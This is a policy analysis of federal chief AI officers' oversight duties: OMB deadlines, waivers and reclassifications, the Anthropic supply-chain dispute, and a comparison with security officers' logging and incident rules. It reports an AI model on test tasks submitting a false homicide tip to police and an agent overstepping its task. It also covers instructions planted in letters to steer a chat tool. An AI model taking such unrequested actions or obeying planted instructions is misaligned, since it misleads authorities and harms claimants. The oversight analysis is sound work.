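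The case with the clearest timeline involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, on a page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to write that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

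The police hadn't noticed either, and found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter had flagged it, so it never reached an investigator. This prevented any harm, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask who wrote the tip.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. An agency would be safer listing the few actions an agent may take, and enforcing that list through permissions, than trying to think of everything the agent shouldn't do.

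These cases can't establish how long developers usually take, because an incident that a developer blocks within minutes rarely makes the news, and Anthropic published both reports voluntarily. The cases also come from testing and internal use, which makes the delay more worrying for agencies. Anthropic was running the models itself and had the logs and its own specialists, yet it took more than two months to find the tip. A vendor looking for one agency's false deadlines among millions of customers' conversations has a harder job and less reason to do it.

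The company responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing. This result is limited evidence that the tools would block different cases, since the engineers already knew what the reported ones looked like.

### Reporting AI incidents

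OMB's memorandum M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to report AI incidents. An agency must tell OMB within 30 days if its chief AI officer excuses the chat tool from testing, but the memorandum doesn't require it to tell anyone outside the agency if the tool gives 30 claimants a false deadline. OMB may learn of some incidents through its periodic accountability reviews. Agencies answer questions about monitoring in the yearly inventory, but they don't have to list what went wrong.

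Federal security rules, GSA's contract clause and complaints about truth-seeking each cover part of the problem, but an ordinary wrong answer from a working system could easily fall outside all three.

Reports about one agency's trouble can also fail to reach the others. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases and notified each agency involved, but it didn't publish their names, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, an officer at another agency, who might run the same kind of public dashboard, has no obvious colleague to call.

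Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who used to lead NIST's testing center, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny. Verification would help with developers' conduct, but for agencies, a simple way of sharing incidents seems more urgent and much easier to arrange. The July case is the best argument for it, because Anthropic found its incidents after learning from another company's failure where to look.

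The Chief AI Officer Council could start with a one-page incident report form, since OMB already asks it to develop shared templates. The form would need the model and version, what it did, how the agency found out, how long that took and roughly how many people it affected. Agencies will underreport if the reports embarrass them, so the Council might have to keep them within government at first, which would leave the public uninformed. The Council would also need a reporting threshold, such as any error that could cause someone to lose money, safety or a legal right. Otherwise the officers would spend their time on minor errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong office hours.

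## Stopping, waiving or accepting: the April 2026 deadline

Suppose the monitoring works, and the benefits agency's chief AI officer learns within a day that the chat tool is giving out a false deadline. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the tool running. Every agency faced a similar decision under M-25-21, in which the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies a year from its date to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI. The year ended on April 3, 2026, and agencies had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fell short.

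FedScoop reported that OMB had approved five short extensions for Homeland Security under the Biden-era rules. An extension at least records that a use isn't ready and when it should be. M-25-21 has no extension procedure, so an agency that wasn't ready had to find another option or miss the deadline.

### The choices open to an agency

Say that on April 3 the benefits agency has tested its chat tool but has no monitoring and no independent review.

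| Choice | Main condition | What it would mean for the chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Document all seven practices | Start monitoring and find a reviewer |
| Pause or retire | Stop the AI function safely | Send the questions to phone staff |
| Reclassify | An official finds in writing that the use isn't high-impact | Argue that the tool only informs people |
| Waive | The chief AI officer finds in writing that a practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Argue that reading a sample of answers would do one or the other |
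| Run as a pilot | Limited scale and duration, the chief AI officer's certification, central tracking, and a way to opt out where possible | Argue that 40,000 answers a month is a trial |

A waiver would be hard to justify, because reading 400 answers takes 33 hours a month and doesn't impede anything critical. The officer would also have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. An agency with no active waivers must say so publicly.

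The pilot exemption fits even worse, because OMB wrote it for "a proposed AI use case" and this tool already serves the public. The agency could take the tool down and relaunch it as a pilot with a few hundred volunteers, but it couldn't honestly call the existing service a pilot.

Stopping the tool sounds simple but is expensive. If half of the chat's users call instead, and each call takes six minutes, the agency needs 2,000 more staff hours a month, or about 12 full-time employees. A manager who sees that figure on April 2 will be tempted to classify the tool as low-impact to avoid stopping it.

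But OMB requires an agency to discontinue only "the AI functionality", so the agency may not have to close the whole service. If the fault is confined to appeal deadlines, the agency could send only those 800 questions a month to a human, which would take 80 hours a month at six minutes each. This wouldn't fix the missing monitoring, but it would be a sensible first response to a false deadline, and an officer could get a manager to agree to it much more easily than to closing the service.

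### What agencies had promised

Agencies' compliance plans, due by September 30, 2025, explained how they would handle high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found roughly 20 of these plans. Nine of the large agencies had published neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy that OMB wanted. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown in their replies.

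Some plans were elaborate. Transportation had a committee to review safety, rights and security, and a database for tracking determinations, waivers and risk plans. Energy had formed a working group that wrote a checklist for identifying high-impact uses, and Homeland Security had completed a risk management framework.

Nearly all the plans covered waivers, although the Securities and Exchange Commission only planned to develop a waiver process. No agency confirmed that it had granted a waiver. At GSA, requests go to both the chief AI officer and a board led by the deputy administrator, according to Langevin. The National Archives would let its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025).

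The Veterans Affairs (VA) plan went furthest in the other direction by giving the chief AI officer authority to suspend or terminate any AI use that fails to meet the minimum safeguards. M-25-21 allows but does not require agencies to grant this explicit power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave the same authority to its chief information officer.

### What FedScoop found in April 2026

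Just after the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and checked agencies' posted AI inventories. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes 15 agencies by name. Three of them, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA), had identified no high-impact uses. The other 12 were in very different positions.

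| Agency | Reply to FedScoop | Public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Complied | All nine compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Complied, and paused or discontinued whatever fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Complied, and removed whatever fell short | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
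| State | Decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; two other uses with no information on appeals |
| GSA | Had not needed to stop anything | No risk levels given |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Still checking its uses | One use reclassified; one deployed high-impact use incomplete |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No reply | No update |

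VA's result is the most impressive. Its 90 uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed finding could be fatal. VA is also the agency that gave its chief AI officer the power to shut uses down, and four uses left its deployed list. The two facts may be unrelated, since FedScoop didn't report who made the decision. It also isn't clear whether staff stopped using all four tools or whether only the list entry changed for some of them.

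NASA's reply doesn't match its inventory. A high-impact use without finished monitoring and an independent review had to stop or get a waiver, and the article mentions neither. The EPA's remaining high-impact use was in a similar position, although the EPA at least admitted that its work was unfinished.

An answer of "none" can also be wrong, as SBA's inspector general argued in the case of the agency's fraud-detection pilot. More than a year after OMB's deadline for large agencies to have an AI governance board, the inspector general also concluded that SBA needed one, FedScoop reported.

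The autumn plans were a poor guide to which agencies would finish on time. Transportation and Homeland Security had described some of the most thorough procedures, but neither had posted an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, which gave them about two years to prepare.

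Nearly all of this evidence comes from agencies' descriptions of their own paperwork. VA filled in 810 fields on OMB's form for its deployed high-impact uses, and none of those fields is for an error rate. Outside checks are rare. GAO has recommended that Homeland Security verify the accuracy of its inventory submissions, and GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

No agency told FedScoop that it had stopped a use because a model behaved badly. The Labor Department came closest when it reported that it had paused or discontinued anything that didn't meet federal standards, but the article doesn't give the number or the reasons. The deadline may still have improved how models behave, because managers may well run tests if they have to report them.

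### A single waiver

The only active waiver that FedScoop described belongs to Energy. It covers a tool that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to search documents for lessons learned from past work. The department's chief AI officer excused the tool from independent review and reported the waiver to OMB. Energy also classifies the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. The department may have been overly careful, or it may have reclassified the tool without removing the old waiver entry.

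Anex-Ries expected waivers to become more common and thought they could indicate how well agencies were managing risk. They are a weaker indicator because a waiver is the most burdensome way to avoid a safeguard. Reclassifying a use removes all seven practices at once, and a program official can do it with a written explanation that never needs renewing. An agency with no waivers may therefore be following every rule, or it may be avoiding some by easier means such as reclassification.

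Langevin described the waiver standard in M-25-21 as more permissive than the Biden administration's. This seems mistaken, because the 2024 policy, as quoted by FedScoop, used the same test, including the words "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A change in the test's wording therefore wouldn't explain it if officers grant more waivers in future.

### Whether reclassification is evasion

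The Department of Energy emptied its list of deployed high-impact uses by relabeling both entries, and did not report switching either off. They were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building chatbots and agents, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA relabeled an AI-powered records management system in the same way.

The timing looks bad because agencies changed these labels around the date when keeping them would have required either seven documented safeguards or a shutdown. The April article also describes only downgrades, whereas a neutral review of old labels should find some that were too low.

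That last point is weaker than it looks, because agencies may have been too cautious at first, in which case most of the errors would be uses wrongly labeled high-impact. OPM made the same argument about hiring. The Office of Management and Budget also allowed for correcting such labels when it explained, in a footnote to M-25-21, that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

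The correction was probably right for the office assistant at Oak Ridge. Someone had labeled a product rather than a use, and how well a laboratory's software drafts meeting notes has little effect on the public. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because its impact depends on the agents employees build with it. The Department of Energy would need to classify each agent separately, and a "not high-impact" label on the product could easily discourage that.

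Other cases look more like evasion. Homeland Security decided that ELITE, a Palantir tool that produces leads for immigration enforcement, wasn't high-impact. According to FedScoop, the department's reason was that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and don't serve as a principal basis for significant decisions. But the definition of high-impact also covers actions, and if officers go to a house because the tool supplied the address, its output is surely a principal basis for the visit. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring to see".

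Health and Human Services labeled two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact and demoted several systems that it had previously considered capable of significantly affecting the public, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. At the government-wide rate, it would have labeled about 55. Research and office tools might account for some of the gap. One of the two high-impact uses is a planned system for checking the identities of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied migrant children, FedScoop reported. The trade outlet HealthLeaders noted that the department's data release didn't include answers to questions about monitoring for harm, appeals or public feedback.

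Readers of an inventory can judge the reasons an agency gives, though they can't establish its motives. A good reason is a checkable claim about what employees do with the output. "Examiners open the full file in 95% of cases" would be a good reason for relabeling the benefits agency's case summaries. "The output is only a summary" would be a bad one, because it describes the format and leaves out how much people rely on it. A chief AI officer can insist on a checkable reason, and can restore the high-impact label if the program office has no evidence for its claim.

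### Homeland Security after the deadline

Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology credited the department for revisiting it at all, but FedScoop reported that some of the changes raised more questions than they answered. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

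By then the department also had a new internal AI policy, which took effect in September. The policy still bars improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". But according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the chief AI officer can waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. Also in September, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the policy.

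Bowman objected that the officer could lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told Wilkinson. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, acknowledged that a waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but she expected that any competent officer could write a justification.

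The critics are right about the prohibitions but less clearly right about the rest. If the officer excuses a high-impact use from testing, OMB's own conditions for waivers still apply. But the surveillance ban is Homeland Security's own rule, and M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to report a waiver of it, so one could remain secret indefinitely. Wilkinson reported no case of an officer using the power. Still, it gives a lot of discretion to someone whom GovCIO's journalists couldn't identify that same month.

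VA and Homeland Security have both given their chief AI officers more power than OMB requires. VA's officer can stop a use that lacks safeguards, and Homeland Security's officer can permit a use the department has banned.

### The order to remove Claude

Both powers apply to one use at a time. In 2026, the president and the defense secretary tried to remove a whole company's models from government in a dispute that began over contract terms.

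Anthropic had prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

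President Trump then announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a designation that can shut a supplier out of defense work. Agencies across the government began to stop using Claude (Alder, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). On March 3, Hegseth made a formal determination for his own department. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

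Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes, and it got opposite results.

- **California.** On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She struck down the designation under a law that protects the defense industrial base. Anthropic lost a claim about the separation of powers, along with its claims against agencies that had taken no action on the ban or only temporary measures.
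- **Washington.** On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorized national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

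The Washington ruling lets the Defense Department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argued on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

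The majority's concern about model behavior was what Anthropic might make Claude do in future. Lin doubted that the government sincerely feared this, since officials were at the same time discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive settings. Neither side's case was about the kind of fault a chief AI officer looks for, such as wrong answers to the public.

### What the dispute meant for civilian agencies

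Some civilian agencies were buying Claude again within months. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" Claude (Alder, 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). GSA's offer of Claude at $1 per user was still open to agencies in September, and Anthropic extended it to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

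Officials' public statements gave agencies little help with planning. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together". The next day, Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering at the Defense Department, posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. The statements could both be true, because the Defense Department's designation doesn't bind Commerce. But a civilian officer deciding whether to build a service on Claude had good reason to wonder how long the service would last.

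Chief AI officers seem to have had little to do with this. The president announced the ban, the defense secretary made the determination, a chief information officer ordered the removal, and judges decided how much of it could remain in effect. Neither Alder nor Huamani mentioned a chief AI officer in reporting the court rulings. Chief AI officers may have helped their agencies find and replace Claude, but they would have been carrying out someone else's decision.

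Replacing a model quickly also creates risks. Suppose the benefits agency's chat tool ran on Claude and the agency switched to another model in early March. All its test results would then be for a model it no longer used, and it would have about a month to repeat the tests and document them before April 3. Three people could do the 46 hours of grading, but if the new model did badly, the agency would have little time to find another. If it later went back to Claude, it would have to test again, because the vendor might have updated the model.

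### The export order in June

Concern about what a model could do led to a much faster withdrawal in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. The company said the order forced it to do so immediately.

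Anthropic traced the government's concern to Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved US organizations.

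The models had been out for only a few days, so few agencies could have depended on them. With an older model, the same kind of order could have shut down the benefits agency's chat that afternoon. The chief AI officer could have prepared for the shutdown but not prevented it. OMB already requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs poorly, and the same plan would work when a model becomes unavailable for any other reason. At a minimum, the plan should list every use that runs on the model, name a second model that has passed the agency's own tests, and state how many calls the phone staff can take during the switch.

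## How the role compares with the chief information security officer

On June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new models, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a more routine order to civilian agencies, whose networks it helps defend. The agencies must fix the riskiest known software flaws quickly but may put off the rest. CISA (2026) ranks a flaw partly by whether attackers already use it and whether the affected machine can be reached from the public internet. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

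At most agencies, the chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for carrying out an order like this. Chief AI officers don't get such orders. Anyone who wants to strengthen the chief AI officer's post will probably use the CISO as a model, because CISOs have had a statute, shared tools and outside inspectors for years.

### What stands behind the security officer

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) covers the security officer's role. *Federal agency responsibilities*, the U.S. Code section containing the act's main duties for agencies, requires the agency head to delegate authority over security to the chief information officer, who must designate a senior security officer. That officer must have professional qualifications, have information security as their primary duty, and head an office with the resources to help the agency comply. Any one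 of these conditions would change the chief AI officer's job, which agencies usually give to someone who already has another job.

The security officer's authority is still delegated from the agency head through the chief information officer, so a security officer who falls out with the chief information officer has little independent power.

The authorization to operate is security staff's best chance to delay a system. Staff first rate the harm that would follow if the system's information were leaked, changed without permission or made unavailable. They then choose protections to match, mostly from a NIST catalog, and an assessor tests whether the protections work. A senior official, often someone other than the security officer, reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The system isn't supposed to run without that official's signature. The benefits agency's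 chat tool needs this approval even if a manager has classified it as low-impact.

CISA supplies much of the rest. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program gives agencies tools that list the devices and software on their networks and find weak points. The U.S. Code also provides for binding operational directives, such as the June order. Its section *Federal information security incident center* provides for a center that compiles information about incidents and warns agencies about threats and vulnerabilities.

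| Support | Security officer | Chief AI officer's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | FISMA | An OMB memorandum at nearly every agency |
| Time and staff | Security as primary duty, with a resourced office | No minimum |
| Approval before launch | Authorization to operate, for every system | Impact assessment and risk acceptance, for high-impact uses |
| Shared tools | CISA's monitoring program | GSA's USAi testing console, for a fee |
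| Orders to all civilian agencies | Binding directives with deadlines | None for a faulty model |
| Logging | Required events, storage times and deadlines | "Ongoing monitoring", with no list of what to record |
| Incident reports | To the federal center, and to Congress within seven days for a major incident | No duty to report outside the agency |
| Outside check | Yearly evaluation by the inspector general or an outside auditor | A reviewer inside the agency, and occasional audits |

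The seven days start when the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has happened, which may be well after the attack. Even so, the duty to report produces useful data. *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024) says agencies reported 32,211 security incidents that year, up 9.9% from the year before. The increase could reflect better detection as well as more attacks. Nobody has even a rough count of wrong answers by federal AI tools.

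### What a detailed logging duty looks like

OMB was far more specific about security logs than about monitoring AI. On May 22, 2026, it issued memorandum M-26-14, Vought's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). The memorandum covers an agency's own systems and those a contractor runs on its behalf, but exempts national security systems and certain defense and intelligence systems.

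Agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, with accurate timestamps. The agency's top security operations center must be able to access them, and CISA and the FBI can also request them after a suspected break-in. The logs must show, among other things, which account performed an operation, which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and who gained new privileges.

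The deadlines run from the release of CISA's technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, gave the release date as August 20. Agencies therefore had to submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA by November 18. They must reach the first level of a four-level scale by December 18 and the third level by July 6, 2027. At the third level, the required logs must cover at least 90% of the hardware and software in a system's inventory.

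Though precise, the rule is inconsistent. Its third level requires only three months of searchable logs, but the same memorandum elsewhere sets a six-month minimum, so an agency could meet the last deadline and still fall short of that minimum.

M-26-14 mentions AI as something attackers use and as a way to analyze logs. It doesn't mention prompts, model outputs or AI agents. Its general wording would still catch some of what went wrong at the benefits agency:

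| Event | What the required logs should show | What they could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent merges two records | The account used and the records changed | That the claimant asked only for a new address |
| The tool gives a false deadline | Perhaps the session and the file the tool opened | The question and the answer |
| A letter contains hidden instructions | Access to another claimant's file, if the tool opened one | The instructions, and a false statement that the claim has been approved |
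| The vendor replaces the model | Probably nothing, if the connection stays the same | The old and new versions |

The memorandum therefore covers agents' actions fairly well but barely covers the content of conversations. That makes sense for a rule about break-ins, because a security analyst mostly needs to know who accessed or changed what, and copying claimants' medical details into a security log would create a new risk.

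CISA's guide comes close to the missing requirement. In it, CISA treats AI outputs as "derived data" and wants agencies to "record enough metadata to support review, reproduction, and challenge of the result", according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. That would be an excellent rule for the chat tool, but CISA wrote it for AI that helps security teams detect and investigate attacks.

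Recording the conversations may be technically easy. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends that customers log prompts, answers and the outside tools that agents call, and keep the logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days. Ninety days would be too short for the benefits agency, where a complaint about a false deadline might arrive after four months. Security staff will often control that setting, so the chief AI officer should ask them about it before launch.

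### What the law did not fix

GAO's *Federal Chief Information Security Officers* (2016) examined how 24 agencies had set up the security officer's role less than two years after FISMA took effect, and found that 13 had not fully defined it. Six of the 13 had not defined the officer's role in overseeing systems run by contractors, and four had not defined the officer's role in authorizing systems. An officer at one of these agencies could therefore have a duty under the law without the matching authority in agency policy.

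GAO also surveyed the 24 officers about what limited their authority. Eighteen said competing priorities between operations and security limited it to a moderate or large extent. Twelve said the same about getting information from contractors, and ten about their place in the hierarchy. The officers had some incentive to say they needed more authority, but the evidence of gaps in agency policy didn't depend on their answers. A chief AI officer faces a similar conflict of priorities when telling the manager of claimant services that her popular chat tool needs to stop answering deadline questions.

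Agencies eventually fixed the definitions. GAO made 33 recommendations to the 13 agencies, and about half were complete by the end of 2017. The Transportation Department completed the last in February 2025, more than eight years after the review. GAO generally closed a recommendation once the agency's policy gave the officer the missing duty, but that doesn't show the officer could carry it out. A separate recommendation that OMB clarify the role was still open in March 2025, and OMB didn't intend to issue the guidance GAO wanted.

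Most security programs remained ineffective despite better definitions. Inspectors general judged the programs at 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), down from 18 the year before (FEDweek, *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*).

Several large agencies still did badly in the evaluations that inspectors released in 2026:

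- **Internal Revenue Service.** The program was "not effective" despite improvements, according to Bracken (2026), in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*. Six of seven sampled systems had critical flaws that staff hadn't fixed within the required 30 days (O'Bannon, 2026, *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*).
- **Veterans Affairs.** An outside auditor found weaknesses in vulnerability management, access controls, incident response and other areas in fiscal year 2025, FedScoop reported. The department disputed the review.
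- **Small Business Administration.** The agency fell below the baseline in nine of ten areas and had slipped in three since the previous evaluation, according to SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026). The tenth, incident response, got the top rating.
- **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.** The inspector general found foundational weaknesses in an understaffed program, according to Bracken (2026), in *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. The bureau's chief information officer said the report lacked context and overlooked significant improvements.

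These four can't be taken as representative of the whole government, since failures attract more coverage than passes. USAID OIG's *FISMA*, for example, found that the foreign aid agency had an effective security program up to April 14, 2025. But Veterans Affairs is a useful warning, because it had the most complete AI paperwork of any agency FedScoop described after the April deadline, yet it keeps failing security audits in which outsiders check its systems directly. No outsider has done a comparable yearly test of its 90 high-impact AI uses.

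FISMA requires agency heads to comply with CISA's binding directives, but the Homeland Security inspector general found that CISA has no power to make them. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed a deadline for secure cloud settings. An earlier directive on known flaws required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalize those that were late, according to the trade outlet SecurityWeek.

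Logging has a similar history. OMB first set detailed requirements in 2021, after attackers reached federal networks through SolarWinds software. GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* reported that more than a dozen hadn't met even the most basic requirements.

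OMB then withdrew the 2021 rule on the day it issued M-26-14, before CISA had written the guide. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that for six months or more, agencies would have a reason not to budget for logging. His estimate was about right, since CISA published the guide on the last day allowed and agencies' plans were due 180 days after the old rule ended.

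### Where a model's fault differs from a software flaw

An inspector could count unfixed flaws at the Internal Revenue Service because an ordinary software flaw has a catalog number and a list of affected versions. An agency looks up which version it runs, installs the patch and checks the version again. Since 2021, CISA has kept a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so every agency knows what to look for.

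If a directive gave agencies three days to fix any model that invents appeal deadlines, the benefits agency would first have to find out whether its model does. If the tool gets the deadline wrong in 5% of answers, the team needs about 60 test questions to be reasonably sure of seeing an error. After a fix, it needs another 60 correct answers in a row to be similarly sure that the error rate has fallen.

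The result might be useless to another agency. Even if that agency uses the same model, its appeals rule, documents, standing instructions and users are different. A warning that "version 4 misstates deadlines" might be true at one agency and false at the other.

Fixing the fault is also harder. A software patch can break something else, but engineers can usually point to the lines they changed. An agency can't retrain a model it doesn't hold, and when the vendor retrains it to stop it inventing deadlines, the model's answers about hardship exemptions may also change. Nobody will know until someone asks about them.

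These differences are easy to exaggerate. Agencies also depend on vendors to repair ordinary cloud software. And they can often contain a model's fault themselves by correcting an outdated document or sending deadline questions to a human, much as security staff switch off a vulnerable feature while they wait for a patch. Many security problems also depend on context, since a product that is safe in one configuration can be insecure in another.

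The larger difference is how security rules reach vendors. FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, made new rules on detecting and reporting flaws mandatory by December 7, 2026, to match CISA's June directive (FedRAMP, 2026). Cloud vendors have to follow those rules without each agency negotiating them, but an agency that wants notice of every new model version has to negotiate for it.

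The security practice of sharing indicators of attack carries over only in part. Security teams share network addresses and file fingerprints so that others can search for the same intruder. A doctored letter that fools a model at one agency is also worth sharing, because it may well work on the same model elsewhere. But a filter that blocks its exact wording won't do much, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in seconds. It would be better to add the letter to every agency's test set. Agencies can use NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to find other kinds of letter to try, but it doesn't show which models are vulnerable today.

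The comparison works much better for the routine parts of security. An officer can't fix a flaw in software or a model that isn't on any list. To reach the third level under M-26-14, an agency must have 90% of a system's equipment and software in a central inventory and update the data daily. The AI inventory, by contrast, is compiled only once a year and has no field for the model's version. Logs and incident reports also carry over well, because an investigator needs to know what happened whether the cause was an intruder or a bad update. Independent evaluation does too, because someone outside the claims office can ask the chat tool 300 questions without a catalog of known flaws.

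### Planted instructions and agent permissions

FISMA requires agencies to protect information and systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. An approved tool that states a false deadline does none of these things, so the chief AI officer and the program manager are responsible for the error. If a tool discloses one claimant's file to another, that is a matter for the security officer. Instructions planted in the material a tool reads can cause either kind of harm, and neither FISMA nor M-25-21 specifies how the two officers should share the work.

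Work on planted instructions is better divided by skill than by the harm done, because nobody knows at first what the harm is. When a clerk finds instructions in white text in a letter, they could be a clumsy attempt to get one claim approved or a trial run for stealing files. Security staff can build the doctored letters and try to break the tool, while the chief AI officer's staff supply realistic documents and judge whether each answer followed the planted instructions. The security officer then limits which files the tool can open, on the assumption that some doctored letter will get through. Whichever office first finds a planted instruction in real use should tell the other the same day.

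Agent permissions need both officers for a different reason. A security reviewer normally asks whether an account has more access than its job requires, and the answer depends on how someone described the job. Permission to merge duplicate records looks proper if the agent's job is described as "maintains claimant records", but excessive if the job is described as changing one address in one record at the claimant's request.

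The program manager should describe the task narrowly, with the chief AI officer's help, and the security officer should set the account's permissions to match. Any later request for more permissions should go back to both officers. This will annoy program offices, especially when the vendor offers a convenient new feature.

The authorization to operate makes this arrangement partly enforceable. A chief AI officer can't refuse an agent its permissions, but can ask the official who authorizes the system to approve it only if the agent has narrow permissions and a separate account. The 2025 memorandum dropped the officer's explicit duty to help with authorizations, but it doesn't prevent the officer from offering to help. At an agency where one person is both chief AI officer and chief information officer, the security officer already works for that person, so AI and security work should be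 easier to coordinate.

### What to copy, and the paperwork objection

Expanding logging would be the cheapest change. CISA must review its guide at least once a year, and OMB could ask CISA to have the guide cover conversations and model versions for high-impact AI. Storage would cost very little. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, the chat tool's 40,000 answers a month would take up less than 10 gigabytes a year. Protecting claimants' private details in the logs would cost more, and the guide should specify who may read the logs.

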